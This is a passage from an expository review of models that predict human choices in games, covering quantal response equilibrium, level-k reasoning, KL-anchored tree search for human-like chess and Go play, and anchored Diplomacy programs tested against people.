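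These models can be hard to tell apart from QRE. In the traveler's dilemma with claims from 80 to 200 cents, a level-1 player who expects the other claim to be uniformly random should claim 200 − 2R, or 80 if that is higher. That gives 190 when the bonus R is 5 cents and 80 when it is 80 cents. The logit QRE at λ = 8 has similar average claims, 183 and 87. Level-1 reasoning with no noise in the reply therefore also predicts the large change in claims that looked like good evidence for QRE.

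### M equilibrium

Goeree and Louis relax both of QRE's assumptions. In an M equilibrium, players choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, but no formula fixes how much more often. Their beliefs about each other's choices can be wrong and can differ from person to person, as long as each player's actions have the same ranking by expected payoff under those beliefs as under the true choice probabilities.

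In Ochs's matching pennies game with X = 4, this gives the same region of choices as regular QRE, where Column never plays Left more than half the time. But Row may believe that Column plays Left 90% of the time, because Up is better for Row whenever Row believes the probability of Left is above 20%.

To test the idea, Goeree and Louis ran five versions of a matching pennies game, chosen so that Nash equilibrium, several forms of QRE and level-k all make the same predictions in every version. For example, giving Row a bonus that depends only on Column's action leaves the predictions unchanged because it doesn't affect which action is better for Row. Choices and stated beliefs differed substantially between the versions, and beliefs didn't match actual play in any of them. M equilibrium allows both results, but QRE can't accommodate either without changing its parameters or the payoffs.

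M equilibrium can do so partly because it rules out less. With two players, one M equilibrium covers at most 1/4 of the possible choice probabilities if each player has two actions, and at most 1/36 if each has three. *S Equilibrium* (2023) still describes these sets as unrealistically large, even in simple games. It also objects that M equilibrium requires beliefs to rank the inferior actions correctly, when identifying the best action might be enough.

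### Predicting choices in new games

An M equilibrium gives a region instead of a probability for each choice, so it can't be scored by likelihood. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, used likelihood to compare models that do give probabilities. They pooled data from ten earlier experiments, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They split the games into ten parts, fitted every model to nine of them and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had served as the test. They did this with ten different splits. Each model therefore had to predict games that weren't used to set its parameters, with one noise level for all of them.

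Nash equilibrium could not be included in the comparison without modification, because in 82% of the games every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person chose. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore added a chance that players choose at random. In the best fit, this random play made up well over half of the prediction.

QRE predicted significantly better than both level-k and Poisson cognitive hierarchy on five of the individual datasets, but both beat it on the pooled data. When Wright and Leyton-Brown sorted the games by type, the same two models beat QRE in nearly every group, including games whose only equilibrium is mixed. The clearest exception was a group of 23 games that players can solve by eliminating strictly dominated actions in two rounds, where QRE beat every other model.

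Quantal level-k, which combines noisy replies with limited reasoning, predicted the pooled data best of the established models. The table shows how many times more likely the test choices were under each of three models than under random play. QRE scored lower than the first model in the table.

| Model | Parameters | Likelihood relative to random play |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy | 1 | about 10^90 |
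| Quantal level-k | 5 | 10^108.7 |
| Poisson quantal cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 10^110.5 |

These factors look enormous because they multiply over many choices. Under Wright and Leyton-Brown's definition, a score is an average over test parts of about 1,390 choices each. A factor of 10^110.5 therefore means that the model gave a typical choice about 20% more probability than random play did, while a factor of 10^90 means about 16% more. In a game with three actions, those probabilities are roughly 40% and 39%. The ranking is statistically clear, but the gain on any one choice is small.

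The search that led to the two-parameter model began with an odd result in quantal level-k. The fitted level-1 players had λ ≈ 6 cents, but level-2 players, whose own λ was about 1.8 cents, acted as if level-1 players had a λ of 20 cents. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that level-2 players were responding to a mixture of level-1 players and people choosing at random, as a cognitive hierarchy assumes. With that assumption, they could use one λ for everybody (about 5 cents) and predict slightly better with three fewer parameters.

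Within a dataset, a model kept its training rank on new test games only 45% of the time. One variant fell from fifth in training to fourteenth in testing.

### What level-0 players do

The fitted models put about a third of people at level 0, where players are assumed to choose at random, and everyone at higher levels responds to them. Hardly anyone would choose at random between a sensible action and one that gives every player a terrible payoff, so in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016), Wright and Leyton-Brown looked for a more plausible description of level-0 play.

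They considered simple rules that a player can follow without predicting what anyone else wants. A player might pick the action with the highest possible payoff, the one with the highest worst-case payoff, or one that could lead to a fair outcome or a high total payoff. Their recommended model combines several such rules using four estimated weights. They chose it for its effect on one version of quantal cognitive hierarchy, but it also greatly improved the other iterative models they tried.

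Level-1 predictions can depend heavily on the rule chosen for level-0 players. If level-0 players in the traveler's dilemma claim 200 cents, the best claim when both players claim the same amount, a level-1 player claims 199 whether the bonus is 5 cents or 80. Level-1 reasoning then no longer predicts the effect of the bonus, which it explained well when level-0 players chose uniformly at random.

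A sufficiently flexible level-0 model can also include strategic reasoning unintentionally. d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) proved in *ElementaryNet* that the level-0 part of GameNet, the leading neural network for predicting play in such games, could compute a noisy reply to an opponent who aims for their highest possible payoff. ElementaryNet prevents this by first reducing the two players' payoffs at each outcome to a single number, such as their sum or difference. A player needs the opponent's payoffs to predict their move and their own payoffs to choose a reply, and the single number doesn't preserve enough information about both.

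On 366 games with 26,553 choices, ElementaryNet alone predicted worse than a two-parameter quantal cognitive hierarchy with random level-0 play. With one level of noisy replies added, it did about as well as GameNet, but adding second and third levels made the predictions worse, perhaps through overfitting. So people in these experiments respond to what they expect from others, and modeling one step of that reasoning gives most of the improvement these models can get.

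### Level-0 play compared with an anchor

A level-0 policy and an anchor both give a model a starting point that needn't be uniform, and a researcher can learn either from data. Level-0 play affects higher-level players through their beliefs about others, while an anchor affects players through a penalty on their own choices. Suppose Row's starting policy in Heads and Tails is to play Heads 80% of the time, Column's is to play Heads 50% of the time, and λ = 1.

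| | Row plays Heads | Column plays Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policies | 80% | 50% |
| Quantal level-1 | 62% | 20% |
| Quantal level-2 | 40% | 30% |
| Anchored equilibrium | 74% | 23% |

A level-1 Row doesn't have the 80% habit and responds to a Column who tosses a coin. Only Column takes the habit into account, by expecting Row to follow it. In the anchored equilibrium, Row keeps most of the habit, and Column knows exactly how much of it Row keeps.

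The models also differ at extreme values of λ. As λ grows, logit players at level 1 and above become uniformly random instead of returning to the starting policy as anchored players do. As λ shrinks, a level-1 player approaches a best reply to the level-0 policy instead of the Nash equilibrium, and that reply may be easy to exploit. Unlike an anchored player, a level-1 player may also use an action that the starting policy never uses.

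A model can have both features. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) gives players a KL penalty for departing from a prior policy and increases the penalty with each further step of reasoning. One parameter sets the initial penalty, and the other sets how fast a player's capacity to reason runs out. If that capacity never runs out, beliefs are mutually consistent, as in an equilibrium. Otherwise, reasoning fades after a few steps, as in level-k.

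### Noise that depends on the game

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected enough data to test whether one λ fits every game. They generated 1,208 games with two actions per player, or 2,416 decision problems when each player's side is counted separately. Each of 4,673 people played 20 games against changing opponents, with no feedback until the end, making 93,460 decisions in total.

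They scored each model's completeness on a scale where random play gets 0% and a neural network trained directly on the choices gets 100%. Nash equilibrium scored 22%, but this overstates its accuracy. The supplement to Zhu and colleagues' 2024 preprint, which gives 24%, explains that the Nash score reflects only how well predictions track the variation between games. By squared error, Nash equilibrium did worse than predicting a 50–50 split in every game.

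The supplement also contains QRE's scores. In the right-hand column, a neural network sets the noise for each game from its payoffs. "Separate beliefs" means that players may think others are more or less noisy than themselves. In those rows, the believed noise also varies by game.

| Model | Same parameters in every game | Noise varies by game |
|---|---|---|
| Logit QRE | 76.5% | 80% |
| QRE with risk aversion | 78% | 86% |
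| QRE with risk aversion and separate beliefs | 86% | 95% |
| Noisy level-1 | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Noisy level-1 with risk aversion | 82% | 91% |
| Noisy level-2 with risk aversion and separate beliefs | 86% | 96% |

Replacing equilibrium with a single step of reasoning gains only one point in the simplest comparison. Letting players misjudge their opponents' precision adds eight points to QRE with risk aversion, although the result is no longer a true QRE, which requires correct beliefs. In the level-2 model with varying noise, people's average precision was 9.28, but they acted as if their opponents' were 1.09. They treated other people as eight or nine times noisier than themselves, an error in the same direction as the one Wright and Leyton-Brown found. QRE's mistake about beliefs thus seems to lie less in assuming unlimited steps of reasoning than in assuming that people judge their opponents'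 precision correctly.

Letting the noise vary by game adds another nine or ten points to the models with separate beliefs. A model that also varies the mix of reasoning levels reaches 97%.

A single λ misses how the noise in people's choices varies from game to game. Suppose your opponent chooses by tossing a coin. In one game, your first action pays 10 against either choice and your second pays 5. In another, your first action pays 20 or 0 and your second pays 0 or 10. The first action is better by 5 on average in both games, so a risk-neutral logit player with a fixed λ chooses it equally often in each. But the first game is easier, because the first action pays more whatever the opponent does, while the second requires weighing a gain in one case against a loss in the other. Zhu and colleagues found that choices were noisier in games with this kind of trade-off, games that take more steps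 of reasoning to solve, and games in which one player can win much more than the other. Choices were less noisy when some equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoffs.

If λ can take any value in each game, it can reproduce any frequency above 50% for the better of two actions, whatever the real cause. Noise that varies by game could therefore hide errors in how the model describes beliefs or tastes. Two checks reduce this concern. The network had to predict the noise in games it hadn't trained on, and Zhu and colleagues then tested the models on 500 new games with new participants. With fixed parameters, QRE with risk aversion and separate beliefs explained 80% of the variation in choices between the new games. It explained 88% when both kinds of noise varied.

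They also combined the features that predict noise into a complexity index. In the new games, people took longer and felt less sure of their choices when the index was higher, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.24. Both correlations are weak, and the features account for only a third of the variation in the estimated noise. Still, the correlations are hard to explain if the varying λ only compensates for errors elsewhere in the model. A model that uses a λ estimated in easy games will overestimate how accurately people play hard ones.

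### Practice and longer games

These large comparisons mostly cover people playing small games for the first time, when correct beliefs are least plausible because nobody has seen how others play. Zhu and colleagues also left out games without a pure-strategy equilibrium, such as matching pennies, where QRE's own-payoff effect is easiest to see. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that equilibrium models may have a larger role in repeated play.

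QRE does come close to human play in a well-known set of twelve repeated games studied by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) reports that the logit QRE's average KL divergence from human play in these games is only 0.0093. A new model that allows the players' choices to be correlated lowers this to 0.0040 and fits better in nine of the twelve games. Some of the improvement comes from the flexibility of giving each action its own margin for error. The simplest version of the model, which doesn't do this, only lowers the divergence to 0.0072.

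Wrong beliefs also matter in games with several moves. In a centipede game, two players take turns either taking the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or passing, which lets the pot grow. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) compares people who choose as the game unfolds with people who write down their plans in advance. The study fits agent QRE, a cognitive hierarchy without noise, and a cognitive hierarchy with noisy replies. The noisy hierarchy fits best in both groups. It fits better than agent QRE because it doesn't assume that players' beliefs are correct, and better than the other hierarchy because it includes noise.

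## Does search anchored to human play predict chess and Go moves better than imitation?

Adding search to an imitation policy makes it much stronger at chess and Go and slightly better at predicting human moves, with larger gains in prediction for stronger players. Unlike a centipede game, which is short enough to work out in full, chess and Go have so many possible continuations that a program can examine only a tiny fraction of them. The imitation policy can direct the search toward moves that people would consider, and it then also acts as an anchor.

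### How the search works

Monte Carlo tree search, in the form used by AlphaZero, runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search hasn't seen before, where a neural network estimates who will win. At each position along the way, the program follows the action with the largest value of

Q(a) + c τ(a) √N / (1 + n(a)).

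Here Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that tried action a, n(a) is the number of those simulations, N is the total across all actions, and τ is the prior. The second term, weighted by the constant c, favours actions with high prior probability that the search has rarely tried. When the search ends, the program's policy gives each action a probability equal to its share of the simulations.

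Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a short explanation of why this resembles an anchored reply. Ignore the 1 in the denominator and write π(a) for the share n(a)/N. The formula becomes

Q(a) + λ τ(a)/π(a), where λ = c/√N.

This is also the rate at which the objective

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(τ‖π)

rises as π(a) increases. Each simulation therefore goes to the action that would raise the objective fastest. At the maximum the rate is the same number α for every action, so π(a) = λτ(a)/(α − Q(a)), the best reply under the forward penalty.

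An example from Frankston and Howard shows how the search plans ahead. A player can go left and receive 1, or go right and then choose between −3 and 2. If the prior is uniform, going right looks bad, because a player who follows the prior afterwards averages −0.5. With c = 1 and about 1,000 simulations, their version of the search chooses −3 less than 0.5% of the time at the second step. Going right is then worth about 1.98, and the search chooses it 98.4% of the time.

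### The sign and the search budget

Jacob and colleagues summarise the theory with a plus sign before the KL term and with λ growing in proportion to c√N. Both details are wrong. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, the paper they cite, subtracts the penalty and gives its weight as

λ = c√N / (|A| + N),

where |A| is the number of legal actions. This is close to c/√N once the search has run many more simulations than there are actions. With a plus sign, the objective would reward a policy for moving away from human play, without limit. An appendix to Jacob and colleagues' paper corrects the weight but keeps the plus sign. The slip doesn't affect their experiments, which ran the ordinary search rule.

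More search weakens the anchor unless c also rises, so the search budget matters to anyone who wants human-like play. Suppose the human prior gives a familiar move 70% and another move 30%, and the search finds the second move better by 0.2 on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1. The table shows the exact solutions for 49 simulations.

| c | λ | Familiar move | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
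| 10 | 1.43 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 64% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 53% | 47% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 37% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 22% | 78% |

With c = 2 and a hundred times as many simulations, the familiar move would fall from 53% to about 10%. Keeping it at 53% would require c = 20.

The shares of simulations only approximate these solutions. If the exact solution stays fixed during the search, no move's share differs from it by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). With 30 legal moves (|A|) and 49 simulations (N), that limit is 0.37, so the shares from a short search can be far from the exact solution. A short search may also never try the move that a person played, which would make the negative log probability infinite. Jacob and colleagues therefore used the exact solution to score probabilities and the simulation counts to score top choices.

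### Why this is planning and not an equilibrium

The search applies the same rule and the same human prior on the opponent's turns, so the replies it predicts are partly human-like. But a KL-anchored equilibrium has a fixed λ for each player, whereas here λ falls as the search visits a position more often. With c = 2, λ is 1 at a position with four simulations and 0.29 at a position with 49. The anchor is therefore stronger at rarely visited positions deep in the tree than at the current position.

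The search also stops after a few moves and relies on the network's estimate of the result. The program then plays one move and starts a new search on its next turn. By contrast, piKL-hedge looks for policies that are anchored replies to one another. The tree search is better described as anchored planning for the player to move, and the earlier bounds on the exploitability of anchored equilibria don't apply to it.

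### A short search improves both prediction and strength

Jacob and colleagues tested this search with Maia, a family of chess models that Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues published in 2020. Each Maia model was trained on roughly 10 million games from the website Lichess to imitate players in one 100-point rating band. For Go, Jacob and colleagues trained their own model on about 73,000 professional games played up to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. The search ran 50 simulations per move. The table gives top-choice accuracy in percent, with standard errors of about 0.1 or less.

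| Model | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Maia1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Maia1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go model | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

The best setting raised accuracy by 0.2 points for players rated around 1100, 0.5 points around 1500 and 1.1 points around 1900. The best c was also lower for the strongest group, meaning a weaker anchor described them better. At c = 0.5, all four models did worse than without search, because the search had begun to replace human mistakes with better moves that people didn't play. Programs without a human anchor match human moves far less often. Three versions of KataGo, a leading Go program that learns from self-play, matched only 35% to 43% of the professionals' moves.

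The search also made the models much stronger. In 1,000 games per setting, Maia1900 with search scored 88% against plain Maia1900 at c = 2 and 92% at c = 1, counting draws as half a win. The corresponding figures for the Go model were 88% and 95%. Some of this advantage could come from search making play less random, so Jacob and colleagues also ran matches in which both sides chose unlikely moves less often. At c = 10, the score fell from 72% to 62% in chess and from 73% to 63% in Go. At c = 1 it hardly changed, so less random play can't explain the results there.

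The settings that scored over 90% look less human by the stricter measure, average negative log probability. At c = 2, search reduced it for Maia1900 from 1.440 to 1.418, equivalent to giving each human move about 2% more probability. At c = 1 it was 1.443, no better than without search, even though top-choice accuracy was still 0.6 points higher. The Go model showed the same pattern.

### A small change in accuracy can hide a large change in strength

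*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) adds search to Allie, an imitation model trained on 91 million Lichess blitz games, in which each side usually has three to five minutes. Allie takes the game so far and both players' ratings as input, and it also predicts how long a person would think about each move. In one version, the number of simulations is proportional to the predicted thinking time and averages 50. If c stays the same, this loosens the anchor in positions where people think longest, because quadrupling the simulations halves λ.

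On 884,049 test positions, Allie matched 55.7% of human moves without search and 55.9% with it. Variable search did better than no search only for players rated about 2300 and above, and overall it matched human moves no more often than always running 50 simulations.

The effect was much larger in games against people. Several versions of Allie and a combination of the Maia models played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. Zhang and colleagues grouped the opponents into 200-point rating bands, estimated each program's performance rating in each band, and compared it with the opponents' average rating. The "mean error" below is the average gap across bands.

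| Version of Allie | Mean error | Largest error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| No search, always the likeliest move for a 2500-rated player | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| 50 simulations per move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Variable search, 50 on average | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

A rating of 2500 is the usual threshold for grandmaster strength. Plain Allie played about 360 points below opponents at that level, even though it was set to play like them. Always choosing the most likely move reduced the shortfall by only about a third and made the program far too strong for beginners. Variable search almost eliminated the shortfall, but it exceeded the level of 1100-rated opponents by about 60 points more than plain Allie did.

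A program can gain almost 400 rating points while its accuracy at predicting human moves barely changes, because accuracy counts every position equally but one blunder can lose a game. If a program has a 2% chance of a serious blunder on each move, it will make at least one in 55% of 40-move games. Removing most of those blunders changes its choice in very few positions. Checking that an opponent plays at a particular strength therefore requires testing it in games as well as on recorded moves.

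All the players knew they were playing a program, which weakens the experiment as a test of human-likeness. Some players praised Allie's human style, but others complained about blunders late in the game and long pauses when only one move made sense.

### Better imitation has overtaken these searches

Allie's gain of 0.2 points is smaller than the gains for Maia1500 and Maia1900, which might suggest that search adds less when the imitation policy is better. The comparison is rough, because the Allie test covers a wider range of ratings and only blitz games.

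Monroe and colleagues report that the largest Maia-3 model, which uses no search, matches 57.1% of human moves on the same test positions as Allie. That is 1.2 percentage points more than Allie with search, from a model less than a quarter of Allie's size. A Maia-3 version with 23 million parameters reaches 56.6%. Maia-3's lead over earlier models grows with the players' ratings, so it improves most at high ratings, where search used to help most.

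Part of the improvement comes from Maia-3 treating each of the 64 squares as a separate input and adjusting the connections between squares to suit the position. Including the seven previous positions also improved accuracy substantially in Monroe and colleagues' tests. The original Maia models used only the current position, so they could not use any clues from earlier moves about a player's plans. A better imitation model could have made some of the gains that search added to Maia.

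Monroe and colleagues showed that better imitation can beat weaker imitation with search, but they didn't add search to Maia-3, so it's unclear whether the same search would improve it by 1 point or not at all. Finding out would require running the anchored search on Maia-3 at each rating and choosing c on separate games.

### What engine analysis adds to Maia-3

The closest evidence comes from Matilda, which combines Maia-3 with a chess engine in a different way. Carlson takes Maia-3's 16 most likely moves and has Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, score each of them. A small neural network then adjusts Maia-3's probabilities, using those scores and information about the position. For each candidate move a, it adds a correction δ(a) to the logit, so that

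π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(δ(a)).

This has the same form as the anchored reply, with δ(a) in place of u(a)/λ. But δ is the correction that best predicts human moves in the training data, so it needn't be proportional to the engine's score. Matilda can therefore learn when strong players agree with the engine. The human prior only selects the candidate moves and doesn't guide Stockfish's analysis of them, so Matilda isn't an anchored tree search.

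The table shows the drop in average negative log probability on games that Carlson kept out of training. The first results column compares the full Matilda model with the 23-million-parameter Maia-3. The other two come from a smaller experiment that trained the same network with and without engine scores, so they show what the scores add. Lc0 is Leela Chess Zero, whose search method is very different from Stockfish's.

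| Player's rating | Matilda compared with Maia-3 | Gain from Stockfish scores | Gain from Lc0 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2800–2900 | 4.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.9% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Above 3000 | 21.9% | 9.6% | 6.6% |

In blitz games by players rated above 3000, Matilda raised top-choice accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%, a much larger gain than Maia1900 or Allie got from search. Between 2500 and 2800, it improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%. Carlson collected engine scores below 2800 only for rapid games, which are a small share of the data, so this small gain doesn't show that search is useless for those players. Below 2500, Matilda had no engine scores and predicted about as well as Maia-3.

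Even for top-rated players, some of the gain may reflect a weakness in Maia-3. Its training gave all games above 2600 combined no more weight than a single 100-point band lower down, so it did little to teach the model how a 3000-rated player differs from a 2700-rated one. Carlson's version without engine scores was trained on elite players' games and still improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%, which suggests that extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. But that version used a small network to correct a fixed Maia-3 model, and retraining Maia-3 on more elite games might achieve more.

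Engine users are another concern, because a model that sees engine scores will predict their moves well. Most accounts rated above 3000 in the raw data were openly labelled programs or accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules, and Carlson removed all of these. Undetected cheats could still inflate the result, although 91% of the 105 remaining players above 3000 became easier to predict.

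Carlson's Go experiment used KataGo's human-imitation network as the prior and a KataGo search to score moves. The scores improved predictions by 1.8% for professionals in 2014–15 and by 2.2% for professionals in 2025. Go programs could not yet beat the best players in 2014–15, so the professionals in the experiment can't all have been copying engines. For strong amateurs the gain was about zero, but the amateur test used a search that took less compute and scored only about a third of the candidate moves, so it may have missed a small benefit.

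### Why search helps more with stronger players

The usual explanation, which Jacob and colleagues also suspected, is that imitation fails to capture some of the planning strong players do. One pass through a network can often identify a natural move, but doesn't always detect that the move loses a piece three moves later. Beginners often overlook such losses too, so imitation may still predict their moves well, but a grandmaster is more likely to see the problem and choose another move.

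Matilda's largest gains fit this account. Carlson looked for positions where Maia-3's top prediction was at least a pawn worse than Stockfish's best candidate. Players rated above 2800 chose a different move in 69% of these positions, and players above 3000 did so in 83%, compared with a baseline of 35%. These positions made up about 5% of the sample but accounted for roughly a third of the improvement from engine scores.

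Elite players need not examine huge numbers of moves for this to be true. In a classic study, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters calculate little more than weaker players do. Maia-3's 16 candidates include the move played 99.7% of the time, even for players rated above 3000, so recognition already narrows the choice to a short list. Calculation may then decide between a few of those moves.

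A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve planning, is that stronger players choose better moves, so any reliable measure of move quality should help to predict their moves, whether they calculated them or recognised them at once. Thinking time can help separate the two explanations, since a player with more time can calculate more. Jacob and colleagues' data support the planning explanation, because search improved predictions more in longer games. For 1900-rated players, the gain rose from 0.8 points in three-minute games to 1.7 points in ten-minute games. For 1500-rated players, it rose from 0.2 to 0.7 points.

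Carlson's results on time pressure suggest the opposite. Matilda's advantage over Maia-3 was 4.1% when players had less than 10 seconds left and 2.6% when they had more than a minute. People with so little time can't be calculating much. But Monroe and colleagues left out moves made under time pressure when they trained Maia-3, so Matilda may just be correcting for situations Maia-3 wasn't trained on. Comparing versions of Matilda with and without engine scores at each level of time pressure would help settle the question.

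## Do anchored agents predict people and play well with them in Diplomacy and Hanabi?

Anchored search predicts people's choices in Diplomacy and Hanabi about as well as imitation does, whereas in chess and Go it predicted them slightly better. But it plays Diplomacy and Hanabi far better than imitation does, and programs built on it have done well in games with people. Players in both games need one another's help, so a program also has to account for how its partners usually cooperate.

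### Conventions that self-play doesn't learn

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres. Each turn, everyone writes orders for their units and reveals them at the same time. A unit can move, hold or support another unit, including another player's, and the side with more support wins a contested region. A player who controls 18 centres wins outright. If nobody does, the usual scoring system in this research divides the points in proportion to the square of each player's centre count, so ten centres earn four times as much as five. Players of equal strength tend to block each other, which makes temporary alliances almost essential. In the no-press version, players can't talk and must propose alliances through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit unasked.

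Suppose two allies have to attack the same place without talking. Each picks North or South, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. People pick North 90% of the time. A program that learns by playing with a copy of itself may settle on either direction. With a human ally, a program that learned North earns 0.9 on average, and one that learned South earns 0.1. More training won't help the second program, because it already earns the maximum of 1 with its copy.

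Anchoring both players to the human policy can remove the bad convention. At λ = 0.5 the game has only one anchored equilibrium, in which each player picks North 98% of the time. At λ = 0.1 the anchor is too weak, and there is another equilibrium in which both players pick South more than 99.9% of the time.

Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest real example, since programs that learn to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not invent English. The problem also appears in no-press Diplomacy, where two programs trained separately and equally well can each look very weak when playing against copies of the other.

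### Accuracy and strength at different values of λ

Jacob and colleagues tested piKL-hedge, their algorithm for finding anchored policies, on no-press Diplomacy. They measured how well it predicted people's orders in 226 games and had it play 700 games per setting against six copies of the imitation policy. Final scores run from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.1, an action that raises the expected score by 0.1 becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to the anchor, and at λ = 0.001, a gain of 0.001 has the same effect.

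| λ | Average score against six imitation policies |
|---|---|
| infinite (imitation) | 14.3% |
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| 0 (unanchored search) | 46.5% |

The first figure is an equal share, and the others have standard errors of 1.4 to 1.7 points. Jacob and colleagues report that at λ = 0.1, the program predicted orders about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. They also report that with a weak anchor (λ = 0.001), it beat unanchored search by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy.

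The gain in score probably comes from better predictions of the other players. Unanchored search models them as playing an equilibrium, but the opponents in this test were copies of the anchor, so an anchored program had an unusually good model of them. The advantage was much smaller in Jacob and colleagues' mixed pool of eight programs, where the anchored program scored 32.9% at λ = 0.001 and the best unanchored search program scored 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points.

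piKL-hedge did not clearly predict people better than imitation at any λ, as Jacob and colleagues acknowledge. In chess, anchored search helped most with strong players, but in Diplomacy the λ = 0.1 version only matched the imitation policy at every skill level. Later descriptions overstate the Diplomacy result. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), for example, cites Jacob and colleagues for the claim that anchoring models strong human players better than imitation in chess, Go, Hanabi and Diplomacy, but their Diplomacy results support only the claim that it does so equally well. The program looks only one turn ahead, which may be too little to improve on imitation, but Jacob and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

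### Predicting a mixture of players

With a single λ, the algorithm treats every player as equally attached to human habits. Bakhtin and colleagues developed DiL-piKL (for "distributional lambda"), which draws a λ for each player from a distribution in every round of the calculation and uses the player's anchored reply for that λ. The predicted population then contains some players who follow the anchor closely and others who mostly maximise their score.

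On most turns, the program Diplodocus draws λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability. This mixture gives large mistakes a higher probability than a single λ does. Suppose the anchor likes two actions equally and one is worse by 0.05. The mixture gives the worse action a probability of 9.6%, as does a single λ of about 0.022. With a gap of 0.2, the mixture still gives the worse action a probability of 3%, but the same single λ gives it only about 1 in 7,800.

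Diplodocus then picks its own action with λ = 0.0001. On the first turn, it uses larger values for every λ, including 0.01 for its own action, so that its openings vary roughly as people's do.

Varying the two settings separately gives several familiar kinds of player.

| λ assumed for the other players | λ for the program's own move | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | infinite | imitation |
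| infinite | 0 | best reply to imitation |
| 0 | 0 | unanchored equilibrium |
| a range | low | Diplodocus |

The other players don't know which λ the program will use, so during the calculation DiL-piKL draws the program's λ from the distribution too. It predicts everyone's moves by trying to find an anchored equilibrium among players whose λ varies, then chooses the program's reply with almost no penalty for departing from the anchor. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that the calculation converges to a unique equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but the proof doesn't cover Diplomacy.

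### Keeping the anchor during training

Jacob and colleagues used the anchor only to choose moves and estimated the value of positions with a network trained on human games. Bakhtin and colleagues also used DiL-piKL during self-play training, keeping the human anchor fixed, so the value network could learn how positions turn out when everyone continues in a strong but fairly human way. Of their two versions, Diplodocus-Low drew λ from 0.0001 and 0.1 during training, and Diplodocus-High drew it from 0.01 and 0.1.

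Starting self-play from a human policy isn't enough to keep the policy human-like. DNVI started with networks trained on human games and then learned by ordinary self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues tracked how well each program's network predicted people's orders in about 630 games held out of training. DNVI drifted away from human play, as did DORA, which started from scratch. Diplodocus-High stayed accurate while its score against a human-trained search program rose substantially.

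### Diplodocus against people

In Bakhtin and colleagues' 200-game tournament with 62 people, each of the four programs played 50 games. Players knew that a program was present but not which player it was. The last column shows how each program scored in separate games against other programs, with standard errors of 1 point.

| Program | Score with people | Rank among 43 regular players | Score with programs |
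|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 | 29% |
| BRBot (best reply to imitation) | 23% ± 4% | 6 | 18% |
| DORA (unanchored self-play) | 13% ± 3% | 32 | 13% |

The ranks use Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opposition and the country each player was assigned, and include only players with at least five games. Both versions of Diplodocus did at least as well as the experts in this group, but the margins of error are too wide to show that they were better than the best people. One person averaged 25% over 13 games. A contractor mistakenly ended about the first 80 games early.

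DORA's 13% was close to the human players' average. The gap between DORA and Diplodocus doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because DORA learned without any human data.

BRBot did learn from human data, and it scored about ten points lower than Diplodocus in the games against other programs, a gap that couldn't be detected in the tournament. In the same games, DNVI, which started from human data but had no penalty, scored 15%, and a version designed to drift less scored 20%. These are the best comparisons for judging the anchor, though they favour Diplodocus somewhat, because five of the eight programs in the opposing pool also used DiL-piKL and Diplodocus had trained against players modelled in much the same way.

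### What the experts thought

Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three Diplomacy experts to judge the four programs without telling them which was which. Each expert reviewed seven games per program, one for each country, and no two experts saw the same games.

| Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest? | Low | High | Low |
| Most human-like? | High | High | Low |
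| Best to cooperate with? | Low | High | Low |

Every answer was one of the two Diplodocus versions. That is mildly encouraging, but three people choosing at random among four programs would have a one-in-eight chance of all picking a Diplodocus version on any one question.

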